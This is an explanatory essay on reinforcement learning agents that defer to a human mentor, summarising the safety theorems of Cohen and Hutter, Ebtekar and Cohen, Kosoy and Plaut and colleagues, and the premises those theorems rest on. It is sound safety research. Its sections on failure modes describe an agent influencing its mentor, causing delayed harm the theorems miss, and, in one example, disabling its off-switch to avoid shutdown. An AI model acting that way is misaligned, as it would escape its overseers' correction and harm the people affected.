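# How agents that defer to a human mentor could fail as they grow more capable

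## What a mentor-deferring agent is and how it decides when to ask

A mentor-deferring agent is a computer program that picks its own actions most of the time but lets a trusted mentor choose when it is unsure what its own action would do. The mentor is usually a human but could be a program that people already trust. A step at which the mentor picks the action is called a deferral or a query. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and can take over in tricky cases, and a backup driver in a self-driving car.

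Most of the work on such agents is mathematical. Researchers define an idealised agent, state what they assume about the mentor and the world, and prove that the agent will probably avoid disasters that the mentor would avoid. It is unclear whether those assumptions still hold once the agent predicts and plans better than the mentor.

### Policies, rewards and world-models

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the world returns an observation (what the agent's sensors pick up) and a reward, which in this literature usually lies between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of past actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The agent and the mentor each follow a policy, even if nobody could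 write the mentor's down.

An agent that plans ahead must weigh reward now against reward later. It does this with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The value of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards, multiplied by (1 − γ) so that the result again lies between 0 and 1.

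To calculate an expectation, the agent uses world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history and action. The agent starts with a set of world-models, called its hypothesis class, and assigns each a positive starting probability, called its prior. After every step, it multiplies each world-model's probability by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one world-model gave the outcome 80% and another gave it 20%, the ratio of the first's probability to the second's grows fourfold. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. This procedure is Bayes' rule, and it works as intended only if the hypothesis class contains the true world, an assumption called realizability.

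### Why trial and error fails where traps exist

A posterior improves with data, which a learner usually gets by trying things. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and in effect rely on trying every behaviour. That works for a board game, but not in a world with traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover the lost value. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

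The simplest illustration has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them. An untried action might be the good one, so the agent has a reason to try it, but if it turns out to be the bad one, the agent can't recover. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no information about which action is which until it has committed to one.

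Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this worry in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They started with a seemingly modest standard of success called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of its policy converges to the best value available from the agent's current situation. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no other policy would do better from there.

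Even this standard is ruinous. Suppose the agent tries some course of action seven times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Now imagine a second environment where the agent sees exactly the same things, but an eighth try would bring maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate that environment, so the guarantee has to cover it. But the agent never makes the eighth try, so it repeatedly falls short of the best available value. The same argument applies to any number of tries, so an agent with the guarantee must repeat every computable course of action, of every finite length, infinitely often from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

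If a course of action has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving five hundred attempts is below 1%, and the attempts never end. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost a great deal of ordinary capacity.

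The proof makes one assumption about the true environment, that rewards do not approach the maximum and stay there. This assumption seems mild, and the result holds without it for every asymptotically optimal agent designed by then. A weaker standard, which asks for good performance only on average over time, barely helps, because the event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Six years later, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from the same difficulty. It proposes a rival design in which the agent's expectations about novel situations include a large imagined loss, and the agent defers to a mentor when it sees a risk of that loss.

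The obvious alternative is an agent that at some point stops experimenting. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that plans optimally under a prior over all computable worlds, can do this. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the very start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103, and any further try has a value of at most about 0.46. The agent therefore takes the safe action forever, even if the second action has since begun to give a reward of 1.

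Deferring to a mentor offers a middle course between reckless exploration and none. In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues present an agent named Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, and it is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents and more than its own mentor, and it deferred on about 7% of steps. This was a toy test with a mentor who never errs about traps. Even in theory, a wrong generalisation can lead Mentee into a trap that no mentor would have chosen, because it simply maximises expected reward whenever it is not deferring.

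### How the 2020 pessimistic agent decides

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) address that gap by changing both what the agent does on its own and when it asks. Their agent does the same calculation at every step.

The agent first ranks its world-models by posterior probability. It then takes them from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds β, the pessimism level, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. At β = 0.95, the agent keeps the fewest top-ranked world-models whose combined probability exceeds 95%, and it ignores the others for the rest of the step.

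For each available policy, the agent then calculates the value in every world-model it has kept and takes the lowest figure as the policy's pessimistic value. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. In symbols, that highest value is Y = max_π min_ν V(π, ν), where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in world-model ν and ν ranges over the kept world-models. The agent plans as if an adversary will choose the world after seeing its policy, though no adversary need exist. Cohen and Hutter adapted the formula from an earlier agent by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which uses the highest value across a set of world-models instead of the lowest. Pessimism makes an agent less willing to explore the unknown, which optimism of that kind encourages.

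Planning for the worst case holds the agent back because it tends to penalize novel actions more than familiar ones. World-models that still have high posterior probability all fit the same data, so they tend to agree about actions the agent has often seen, and the worst case is close to the average. They may disagree widely about a novel action, and the agent then goes by the lowest prediction. The threshold is needed because a rich enough hypothesis class contains, for any action, some world-model in which that action ruins everything, so a minimum over the whole class would make every policy look worthless. Cohen and Hutter report that Chris Gaskett found in 2003 experiments that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

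To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent uses a second set of hypotheses alongside its world-models. These mentor-models are policies that the mentor might be following, and the agent updates their probabilities only on steps where the mentor acted. The agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each according to its posterior probability, and calculates X, the value that mentor would obtain in that world. This kind of draw is called Thompson sampling. It is useful because the agent keeps drawing a hypothesis in which the mentor would do very well for as long as that hypothesis has some probability.

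The agent also draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2, and defers if X is greater than Y + Z. Because the agent judges its own best plan by the worst case and the mentor by a random draw, anything that widens the disagreement between world-models lowers Y and shifts the comparison toward asking. The noise makes the chance of a query depend on how far X exceeds Y. If the gap is g, the chance is g/2 under uniform noise on that range, so queries become rare as the gap closes. Since X and Y both lie between 0 and 1, this part of the rule can never make a query more likely than not.

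If Y is exactly 0, meaning that every policy is worthless in at least one kept world-model, the agent defers with certainty, regardless of the comparison. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. To stop it from recurring forever, they require that the agent's actual rewards always stay above some small positive number, even though the agent still treats a reward of 0 as possible.

When the agent defers, the mentor picks the action for that step, and the agent learns from both the choice and what happens next. The agent decides when to ask, rather than the mentor watching for trouble and interrupting. Cohen and Hutter think this is an advantage, because a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same mentor could be trusted never to stumble into such a complicated sequence alone. The drawback is that if the agent's own calculation does not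 trigger a query, nothing else in the design will.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, that the probability of a query goes to zero, and that a high enough β makes the agent unlikely to be the first to cause an unprecedented event, provided the event is not too complex. The agent is an idealisation that nobody could compute without a very simple hypothesis class.

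### A worked example

This example covers a single step with γ = 0, so only the next reward counts. The agent has three world-models, with posterior probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. It can take a routine action, a novel action, or the action the mentor usually takes, and it is certain that the mentor, if asked, would take the usual action. The table gives the reward each world-model predicts for each action.

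| Action | Model A (0.90) | Model B (0.07) | Model C (0.03) | Worst case at β = 0.95 | Worst case at β = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Novel | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mentor's usual | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.95, model A alone covers too little, but models A and B together cover 0.97, so the agent ignores model C. The novel action has the highest worst-case reward under A and B, so Y = 0.9. The mentor's action yields at most 0.8 in every world-model, so X cannot exceed Y, and the agent takes the novel action without asking. An ordinary maximiser of expected reward would also take the novel action, because it yields about 0.92 averaged over all three models, compared with about 0.79 for the mentor's action and 0.6 for the routine one.

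At β = 0.98, models A and B cover only 0.97, so the agent must also consider model C. The worst case is now 0 for the novel action and 0.5 for the mentor's usual action, so the routine action has the best worst case, and Y = 0.6. With probability 0.97 the agent draws model A or B, which gives X = 0.8. It then defers if the noise is below 0.2, which has probability 0.1 because the noise is uniform between 0 and 2. If it draws model C, X is 0.5 and it does not ask. The overall chance of a query is therefore 0.97 × 0.1, or 9.7%. The other 90.3% of the time, the agent takes the routine action. It will not take the mentor's usual action on its own, even though that action has the higher average, because model C predicts only 0.5 for it.

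By the agent's own probabilities, this caution lowers its expected reward from about 0.92 to about 0.62 in order to avoid a 3% chance of getting nothing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a reward of zero represents. A β of 0.98 is far too high if zero means a wasted afternoon, but it may be too low if zero means a trap.

The agent's behaviour also changes in jumps as β increases. Any β from 0.90 up to just below 0.97 gives the same behaviour as 0.95, and at 0.97 the behaviour flips. The designer can see where the jump lies in a three-model example, but with millions of world-models, or infinitely many, the designer sets β without knowing which unlikely worlds it includes.

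A query can also change what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the predicted rewards are certain, not averages. The agent asks, the mentor takes the usual action, and the reward is 0.8. The agent rules out model C, which had predicted 0.5. Models A and B now share all the probability, so at the next step the agent takes the novel action without asking, even at β = 0.98. It does so although the query only showed that model C was wrong about the usual action, and did not show that the novel action was safe.

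If model C, like the others, had predicted 0.8 for the mentor's action, the agent would have copied that action without needing to ask, and would have learned nothing about model C from the result. A world-model that fits everything observed so far and predicts ruin only from an untried action stays under consideration until someone tries that action, and world-models of this kind are what make the agent safe. If model C had predicted 0 for all three actions, the zero condition would have applied at β = 0.98 and the agent would have been certain to defer.

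### What greater capability could break

"More capable" here means that the agent predicts and plans better than its mentor, and that its actions lead to situations the mentor has never encountered. The decision rule doesn't check for either condition. Such an agent could fail in four ways.

The agent's earlier actions shape what the mentor sees and hears, so they can influence what the mentor chooses when the agent asks. Mentors can also err without any such influence, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor who takes over starts from whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have left. On questions that no human understands, even an honest and careful mentor may do no better than guess. The agent may also never ask, if the true world is missing from its hypotheses and the world-models it has kept all make the same wrong prediction.

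## What the safety theorems promise and what they assume

Each of these four failures would break a premise of at least one theorem, so the exact statements matter. The theorems also use different criteria for success. Some concern events the agent should never be the first to cause. Others compare the agent's reward, or its chance of avoiding catastrophe, with the mentor's.

### The 2020 safety theorem

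Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of records, where a record is a history together with the action that follows it. The event happens when the agent's own record is in the set. For example, E might contain every record that ends with the command to shut down a power grid. The designers don't need to know how to describe E or recognise it when it happens. But some program must be able to decide, within set limits on time and memory, whether any record belongs to E.

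Their Theorem 11 covers every event of this kind. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time through an action of its own. Either the mentor picks the action that first brings E about, or E never happens. Here μ is the true world, w(μ) is its prior probability, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but only the first occurrence of E.

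The proof relies on an imaginary world-model, μ_E, which matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The hypothesis class contains every world-model that a program can run within the chosen limits. μ_E stays within those limits even though it must check for E at each step, so it is in the class and has a positive prior.

Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c_E. If the posterior probability of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent must keep μ_E, because the world-models it keeps have a total probability above β, which leaves less than 1 − β for the ones it ignores. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers a plan with a positive worst case if there is one, and otherwise the zero condition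 applies and the mentor chooses the action.

The argument fails only if misleading evidence lowers the true world's posterior, and μ_E's with it. By Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that the true world's posterior ever falls to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c, whatever the agent does. Setting c to the largest factor by which that posterior can fall while μ_E's stays above 1 − β gives the theorem's bound.

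### How much pessimism the theorem needs

The constant c_E is the ratio w(μ_E)/w(μ), so c_E · w(μ) equals w(μ_E), the prior weight of the ruinous copy. The chance of failure is therefore at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E). If that weight is one in a million and the designer wants a failure bound of 1%, β must be at least 0.99999999.

At this β, the agent has at most a 1% chance of being the first to cause one or more of the events whose ruinous copies each have a prior of at least one in a million. The 1% covers all these events together because the proof can fail only if the true world's posterior collapses, and the same collapse accounts for every event.

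One in a million is a high weight, however. A common convention gives a program of n bits a prior of about 2^−n, so a millionth corresponds to only 20 bits. If a ruinous copy took 100 bits to describe, 1 − β would have to be about 8 × 10^−33, and a description of the real world would presumably take far more than 100 bits. Greater capability makes this worse, because an agent that can consider more hypotheses has to spread its prior over more of them.

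As a remedy, Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor take all the actions for an initial period, and that the agent then start with the posterior from that period as its prior. This would make w(μ) much larger, but not arbitrarily close to 1, because every world-model that differs from the truth only about things the mentor never tried fits the mentor's data as well as the truth does. The remedy also leaves c_E unchanged for any event that did not occur during the initial period, so complicated events still need a β very close to 1.

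The required β also affects how useful the agent is. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would often do better than a human, because people frequently miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. By the same rule of thumb, an agent with β at 0.99999999 would probably exploit only patterns it is more than 99.999999% sure of. Their informal argument for high performance assumes much less pessimism than their formal argument for safety, and nobody has shown how much of the advantage over humans remains at the higher level.

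Two corollaries extend the theorem. If a program within the limits can identify the actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes any of them. The agent also probably has no incentive to cause an unprecedented event as a means to another end, because its pessimistic value after the event is zero.

### Matching the mentor while asking less

The 2020 paper proves that, with probability 1, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and the chance that it queries the mentor goes to zero. Both performance results assume that the hypothesis class contains the true world and that the mentor-models include the mentor's actual policy.

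The proof that the agent matches its mentor is by contradiction. Suppose the agent forever gives some probability to a mentor-model and a world-model in which the mentor would do noticeably better than the agent's own plan. Each time this gap appears, the agent queries the mentor with at least some fixed probability. Sometimes the mentor therefore acts for several steps in a row, and the agent learns what results. The world-models the agent keeps come to agree about those steps. If the mentor's advantage lay there, the agent would already have found it through worst-case planning, so the advantage must lie further ahead. The same reasoning applies to any number of steps, but discounting makes the distant future negligible, so the advantage cannot stay noticeable, which contradicts the assumption.

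The agent can also surpass its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. At any level of pessimism β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so even high pessimism does not reduce it to imitating its mentor.

These results have two weaknesses. They describe only the limit and don't indicate how long the agent takes to get there. Like asymptotic optimality, they also assess the agent only *from its current situation*, so an agent stuck in a trap can still satisfy them. Protection against traps therefore comes entirely from the safety theorem and the mentor.

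### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's design, from April 2026, achieves similar caution without a worst-case calculation. The agent maximises ordinary expected value, averaged over all its world-models. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where the designer chooses a large L. An agent that already gets rewards near the top of this range can gain little from trying anything new and could lose a great deal. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to golden handcuffs, pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving.

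Suppose L is 1,000, and the agent gives a novel action a 99.5% chance of a reward of 1 forever and a 0.5% chance of −1,000 forever. The expected value is about −4, so the agent prefers any familiar action with a positive value and does not ask for help. It asks a mentor to choose the action for a step only when the predicted value of its best available plan is −1 or lower. If the agent believes that every plan has a chance p of a permanent loss of L, the best plan is worth at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A chance of 2/(L + 1), or about 0.2% when L is 1,000, is therefore always enough to make the agent defer.

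The agent also defers on a schedule, whether or not it sees any danger, and this is its only deliberate exploration. At step t, it starts a mentor rollout with probability t^(−1/3), handing control to one mentor for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) consecutive steps. With γ = 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of starting a rollout of about 12 steps at step 1,000, and a 1% chance of starting one of about 23 steps at step one million. If there are several mentors, the agent picks one at random with preset probabilities.

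The share of time spent in rollouts goes to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.9, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the expected number of rollout steps is about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion. A person could hardly supply that many steps, so at these rates the mentor would probably have to be a trusted program for most tasks.

The safety theorem uses the same idea as the 2020 one. The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can generate, in a broad technical sense, and shorter programs receive more weight. It therefore includes programs under which the world continues as before until E first occurs and then gives −L forever. No evidence can count against such a program before E occurs. Write K(E) for the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether E has occurred. The probability that the agent assigns to ruin when E first occurs is then at least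 about 2^−K(E), up to a constant factor. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a fixed constant, that probability is enough to push the predicted value to −1 or below. The agent's own optimising policy then never causes E until a mentor has done so.

This result improves on Theorem 11 because it holds with certainty, not just with high probability, and because the required L does not depend on how complicated the true world is. The safety proof does not use the weight of the true world, although the performance results do.

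### What the Golden Handcuffs bounds come to

A larger L covers more complicated events but may also cause more deferrals. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the trigger fires, over the agent's entire lifetime, is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)).

The number of false alarms is limited. The trigger can fire only if the agent assigns a discount-weighted probability of at least 1/L to a negative reward. No negative reward ever comes, so each such prediction makes the agent's mixture of world-models lose credibility relative to the true model. The mixture can lose at most ln(1/w(μ)) in total this way, because the true model already has weight w(μ) in it.

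With L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and w(μ) = 2^−100, the bound is 1,000 × 10 × 69.3, or about 693,000 deferrals, though the actual number might be far lower. But an L of 1,000 covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 10 bits, and it is hard to think of a catastrophe that such a short program could identify. To cover 30 bits, L must be about a billion, which raises the bound to roughly 740 billion deferrals, and each further bit doubles it.

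The main performance theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, excluding any that it almost never samples. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the result as regret of order T^(2/3+ε) after T steps, where regret is a shortfall against some reference policy and ε is any positive number. More precisely, they bound the expected sum of the *squared* shortfalls and show that the number of steps with a shortfall of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The plain sum could grow faster, up to roughly T^(5/6), but the average shortfall per step would still go to zero. As in the 2020 paper, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation.

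Unlike the 2020 result, this one bounds how quickly the agent learns, but the constants are enormous. With a single mentor and the same values of L, γ and w(μ), the bound improves on the trivial one (that no squared shortfall exceeds 1) only after about 2 × 10^25 steps. The theorem shows that the agent eventually learns, but gives no assurance about any period an operator would care about. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments on the trade-off between performance and safety.

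They also acknowledge that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If an outcome requires superhuman ability that no mentor has, and L is large enough to cover it, the agent can't bring it about either. More powerful or adventurous mentors would relax this limit, but the designers would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

### Counting the regret from the start

A stricter test of performance is to run the agent and a reference policy separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. Passing this test requires the world to have more structure, and the usual assumption is that it is a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

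Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a guarantee of this type for worlds with traps. Plaut and colleagues explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* that the result requires finite numbers of states and hypotheses. The mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor, must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the optimal one. Under these conditions, the agent's average regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. This regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its advisor. The two conditions on the advisor make this possible, because anything the advisor does is safe to copy and the agent can look for the best action among those.

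Kosoy's regret bound assumes a finite number of states and grows in proportion to that number. With enough time, the agent can ask for help in every state. Plaut and colleagues object that in the real world the exact same state never appears twice.

### Why some agents must keep asking

If states never repeat, the agent has to generalise from situations it has asked about to ones it hasn't. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues show that this can be impossible. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from what the mentor does.

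They assume that knowledge transfers between similar situations, a premise they call local generalization. If the agent takes the action the mentor would take in a different situation, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in the current situation by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two. Even under this assumption, any algorithm whose rate of queries goes to zero will fail in some cases where a perfectly safe mentor exists, with the probability of catastrophe approaching 1 as the number of rounds grows.

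The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help predict the right action in any other section. Both actions are perfectly safe at the boundaries, so the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the fixed multiple is 1, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

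This worst case requires a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, which for two actions is the size of the largest set of situations where each possible assignment of actions is matched by some policy in the class. If the VC dimension is finite, the result holds as long as the inputs are not too concentrated in a small region. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the result holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs freely.

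The algorithm combines two rules. To keep mistakes rare, it keeps a weight on each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of candidates that predicted the mentor's answer wrongly. To limit the harm from each remaining mistake, it acts on a candidate's proposal only if the current situation is close enough to one where it has seen the mentor take the same action, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the time horizon grows, the gap between the mentor's total chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's goes to zero, and so does the rate of queries.

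Both premises are necessary in some form. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, the agent can't guarantee safety even when the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread out.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's regret into two parts. The first measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the second measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in the states the agent reaches. If R is the agent's total regret in the catastrophe model, then over T steps the first part is at most T·R and the second is at most R. R goes to zero as T grows, so the average regret per step also goes to zero.

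This comparison does start from the first step, so an agent that falls into a trap on that step, while the mentor goes on to high reward, has a regret of nearly T and fails the test. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first guarantee of this kind for worlds with both infinitely many states and irreversible errors. However, their agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's can approach the optimum.

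Average regret and the query rate again fall slowly. If n numbers describe a state, both the total regret and the number of queries over T steps grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10 and constants ignored, the agent asks on about half of the first million steps, and the query rate falls to 1% only after 10^44 steps. This is because the agent needs queries scattered throughout an n-dimensional space, and the number required grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce that number.

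They acknowledge other limits. The agent must observe the full state, know the class of mentor policies, and compute distances between states perfectly. They compare the last requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains a major open problem. Running the agent also takes a lot of computation. The algorithm in the 2024 paper tracks a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. For a million rounds, with n = 10 and a VC dimension of 10, their upper bound on the length of that list is about 10^73.

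### The premises

The guarantees rest on six premises, though no design needs all of them.

1. **Safe mentor.** The mentor does not cause the catastrophe, whatever situation the agent hands over, including one in which something has corrupted the mentor's judgement.
2. **Learnable mentor.** The mentor follows one policy throughout, and the agent's set of candidate policies includes it.
3. **Realizability.** The agent's hypothesis class contains the true world.
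4. **Simple enough catastrophe.** For each catastrophe, the agent gives enough prior weight to a world-model in which it leads to ruin. How much is enough depends on β or L.
5. **Similarity.** The right action in one situation is nearly right in similar ones, and the agent can tell how similar two situations are.
6. **Computing power.** The agent can carry out the calculation that its design prescribes.

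| Design | Mentor (premises 1 and 2) | Hypothesis class (premises 3 and 4) | Similarity (premise 5) | Computing power (premise 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter | Never causes the catastrophe; for the performance results, its policy is among the agent's mentor-models | Contains the true world and a ruinous copy for each event; β close enough to 1 | Not needed | Intractable unless the class is very simple |
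| Golden Handcuffs, Ebtekar and Cohen | No mentor causes the catastrophe; no list of candidate policies needed | All environments that programs can generate; L at least 2^(K(E) + C); true world included for the performance results | Not needed | No computer can run it exactly |
| Delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy | Takes only safe actions and sometimes the optimal one | Finitely many hypotheses, including the true world; finitely many states | Not needed | An exact posterior over the finite class |
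| Avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues | Almost always safe, or the guarantee is worth little; fixed policy from a known class of limited complexity | No world-models | Local generalization; exact distances to past queries | A list of policies that can be astronomically long |
| Irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues | Need not be optimal, but sets the standard the agent approaches; fixed policy from a known class of limited complexity | No world-models; fully observed states | Local generalization, also for how states change; exact distances to past queries | A similar list of policies; not ready for practical use |

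## Which harms the theorems count as the agent's doing

Both safety theorems concern events that the agent is not the first to cause, so their value depends on what it means to cause an event. Cohen and Hutter define this narrowly. An event E happens when an action completes a record in E, and whoever chose that action counts as having caused E. If the mentor chose it, the event does not count as the agent's doing, even if the agent's earlier actions prepared it or influenced the mentor's choice.

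This definition covers harm by omission, because doing nothing is also an action. A record that shows a spreading fire and ends with "wait" can belong to an event, and so can one that ends with "open the gas valve". If every available action would complete some unprecedented event, and the agent has kept a ruinous copy for each, the zero condition applies.

The theorems are a poor fit for harm that the agent only learns about afterwards. Suppose an agent sends an unusual switching command, the power grid fails a second later, and the agent then observes the failure. If E contains the records in which the sensors have reported a blackout, the record that ends with the switching command is not in E, but the next record is in E whatever the next action is. The ruinous copy therefore predicts zero reward for every plan, and the mentor chooses the action at which E counts as happening. The theorem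 still holds, even though the grid failed after the agent's own command.

Ebtekar and Cohen treat the same behaviour in their agent as a safeguard. The agent yields as soon as the event occurs, and the mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. This helps if the blackout is the first stage of something worse, but not if it is itself the catastrophe.

An event is also a set of records, not states of the world. If an agent poisons a river that has no sensors, no observation ever reveals the harm. The poisoning can still count as an event, but the test for it must be longer because it has to include the chemistry needed to infer the harm from the agent's actions.

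### Harm that arrives later

When Cohen introduced the 2020 design in a forum post that February, he pointed out that taking an action that *eventually* causes E is a different event from causing E. The first event happens as soon as the agent acts, so the theorem can apply to it. But that event may be too complex to meet the limits on time and memory that E meets.

Suppose an agent buys components for a factory, and each step is a day. It can sign a binding contract with a cheap supplier, for a reward of 1 a day, or with a more expensive one, for 0.6 a day. The cheap contract will drive every other supplier out of business and lead to a permanent shortage after three years, or 1,095 days. The reward depends only on the price, so it would stay at 1 even during the shortage. If E is the event that the stock report shows a shortage, signing the cheap contract does not make E happen.

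The agent still has some reason to avoid the cheap contract, because the ruinous copy for E predicts zero reward once the shortage arrives. But that copy also predicts three years of full reward first, so under it the cheap contract is worth 1 − γ^1095, which is 0.67 when γ = 0.999. If the agent's other remaining world-models give the cheap contract at least that value, its worst-case value is higher than the 0.6 from the more expensive contract, and the agent signs the cheap one. If the agent expects the mentor to choose the more expensive contract and earn 0.6, it signs without asking the mentor.

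After signing the contract, the agent often defers to the mentor, but by then the mentor can't cancel it. In the world-models the agent is likely to draw, the mentor would now earn 1 a day, compared with a worst case of 0.67, so under the uniform noise described earlier the agent defers on about one day in six.

A more far-sighted agent, with γ = 0.9999, would sign the more expensive contract, because the worst case for the cheap one is only 0.10. However, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the number of deferrals is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the same increase in γ would multiply that bound by ten in their design. Their design can also compensate with a larger L. If the agent is certain that a plan leads to E after k steps, multiplying L by 1/γ^k restores the deterrent. For the cheap contract, that factor is about 3 at γ = 0.999, but about 10^50 at γ = 0.9.

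These deterrents make delayed harm less attractive, but they fall short of the guarantee that the theorems give for immediate harm. Extending that guarantee to delayed harm would require defining E as something like "the agent signs a contract that has at least a 10% chance of ending in a shortage". Testing for a shortage requires reading one number from a stock report, but testing for this event requires simulating the suppliers for years ahead. The test also has to assume what the agent will do in the meantime, because a later action might avert the shortage. In the 2020 design, the simulation may exceed the limits on time and memory. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, any model of the world inside the test adds to K(E), so the required L does depend on how complicated the world is.

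If the forecast has no end date, there may be no program that can decide whether the event occurs. Setting an end date fixes this, but *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of designs that discourage agents from changing the world more than necessary, points out that any harm after that date is not counted. A three-year window would include the harm from the contract only if the shortage arrived within those three years.

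Researchers working on those designs have had the same difficulty with judging actions one at a time. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals, such as staying switched on. In one example, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With γ = 0.9, the goal of staying on has a value of 10 if the agent disables the switch immediately, and 9 if it waits one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, although the agent is really choosing between a value of 10 and being shut down.

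The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing further and compare the results. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) finds that this catches only some delayed effects. If the task requires an action with a delayed side effect, the agent has no incentive to undo that effect afterwards. The paper recommends comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start.

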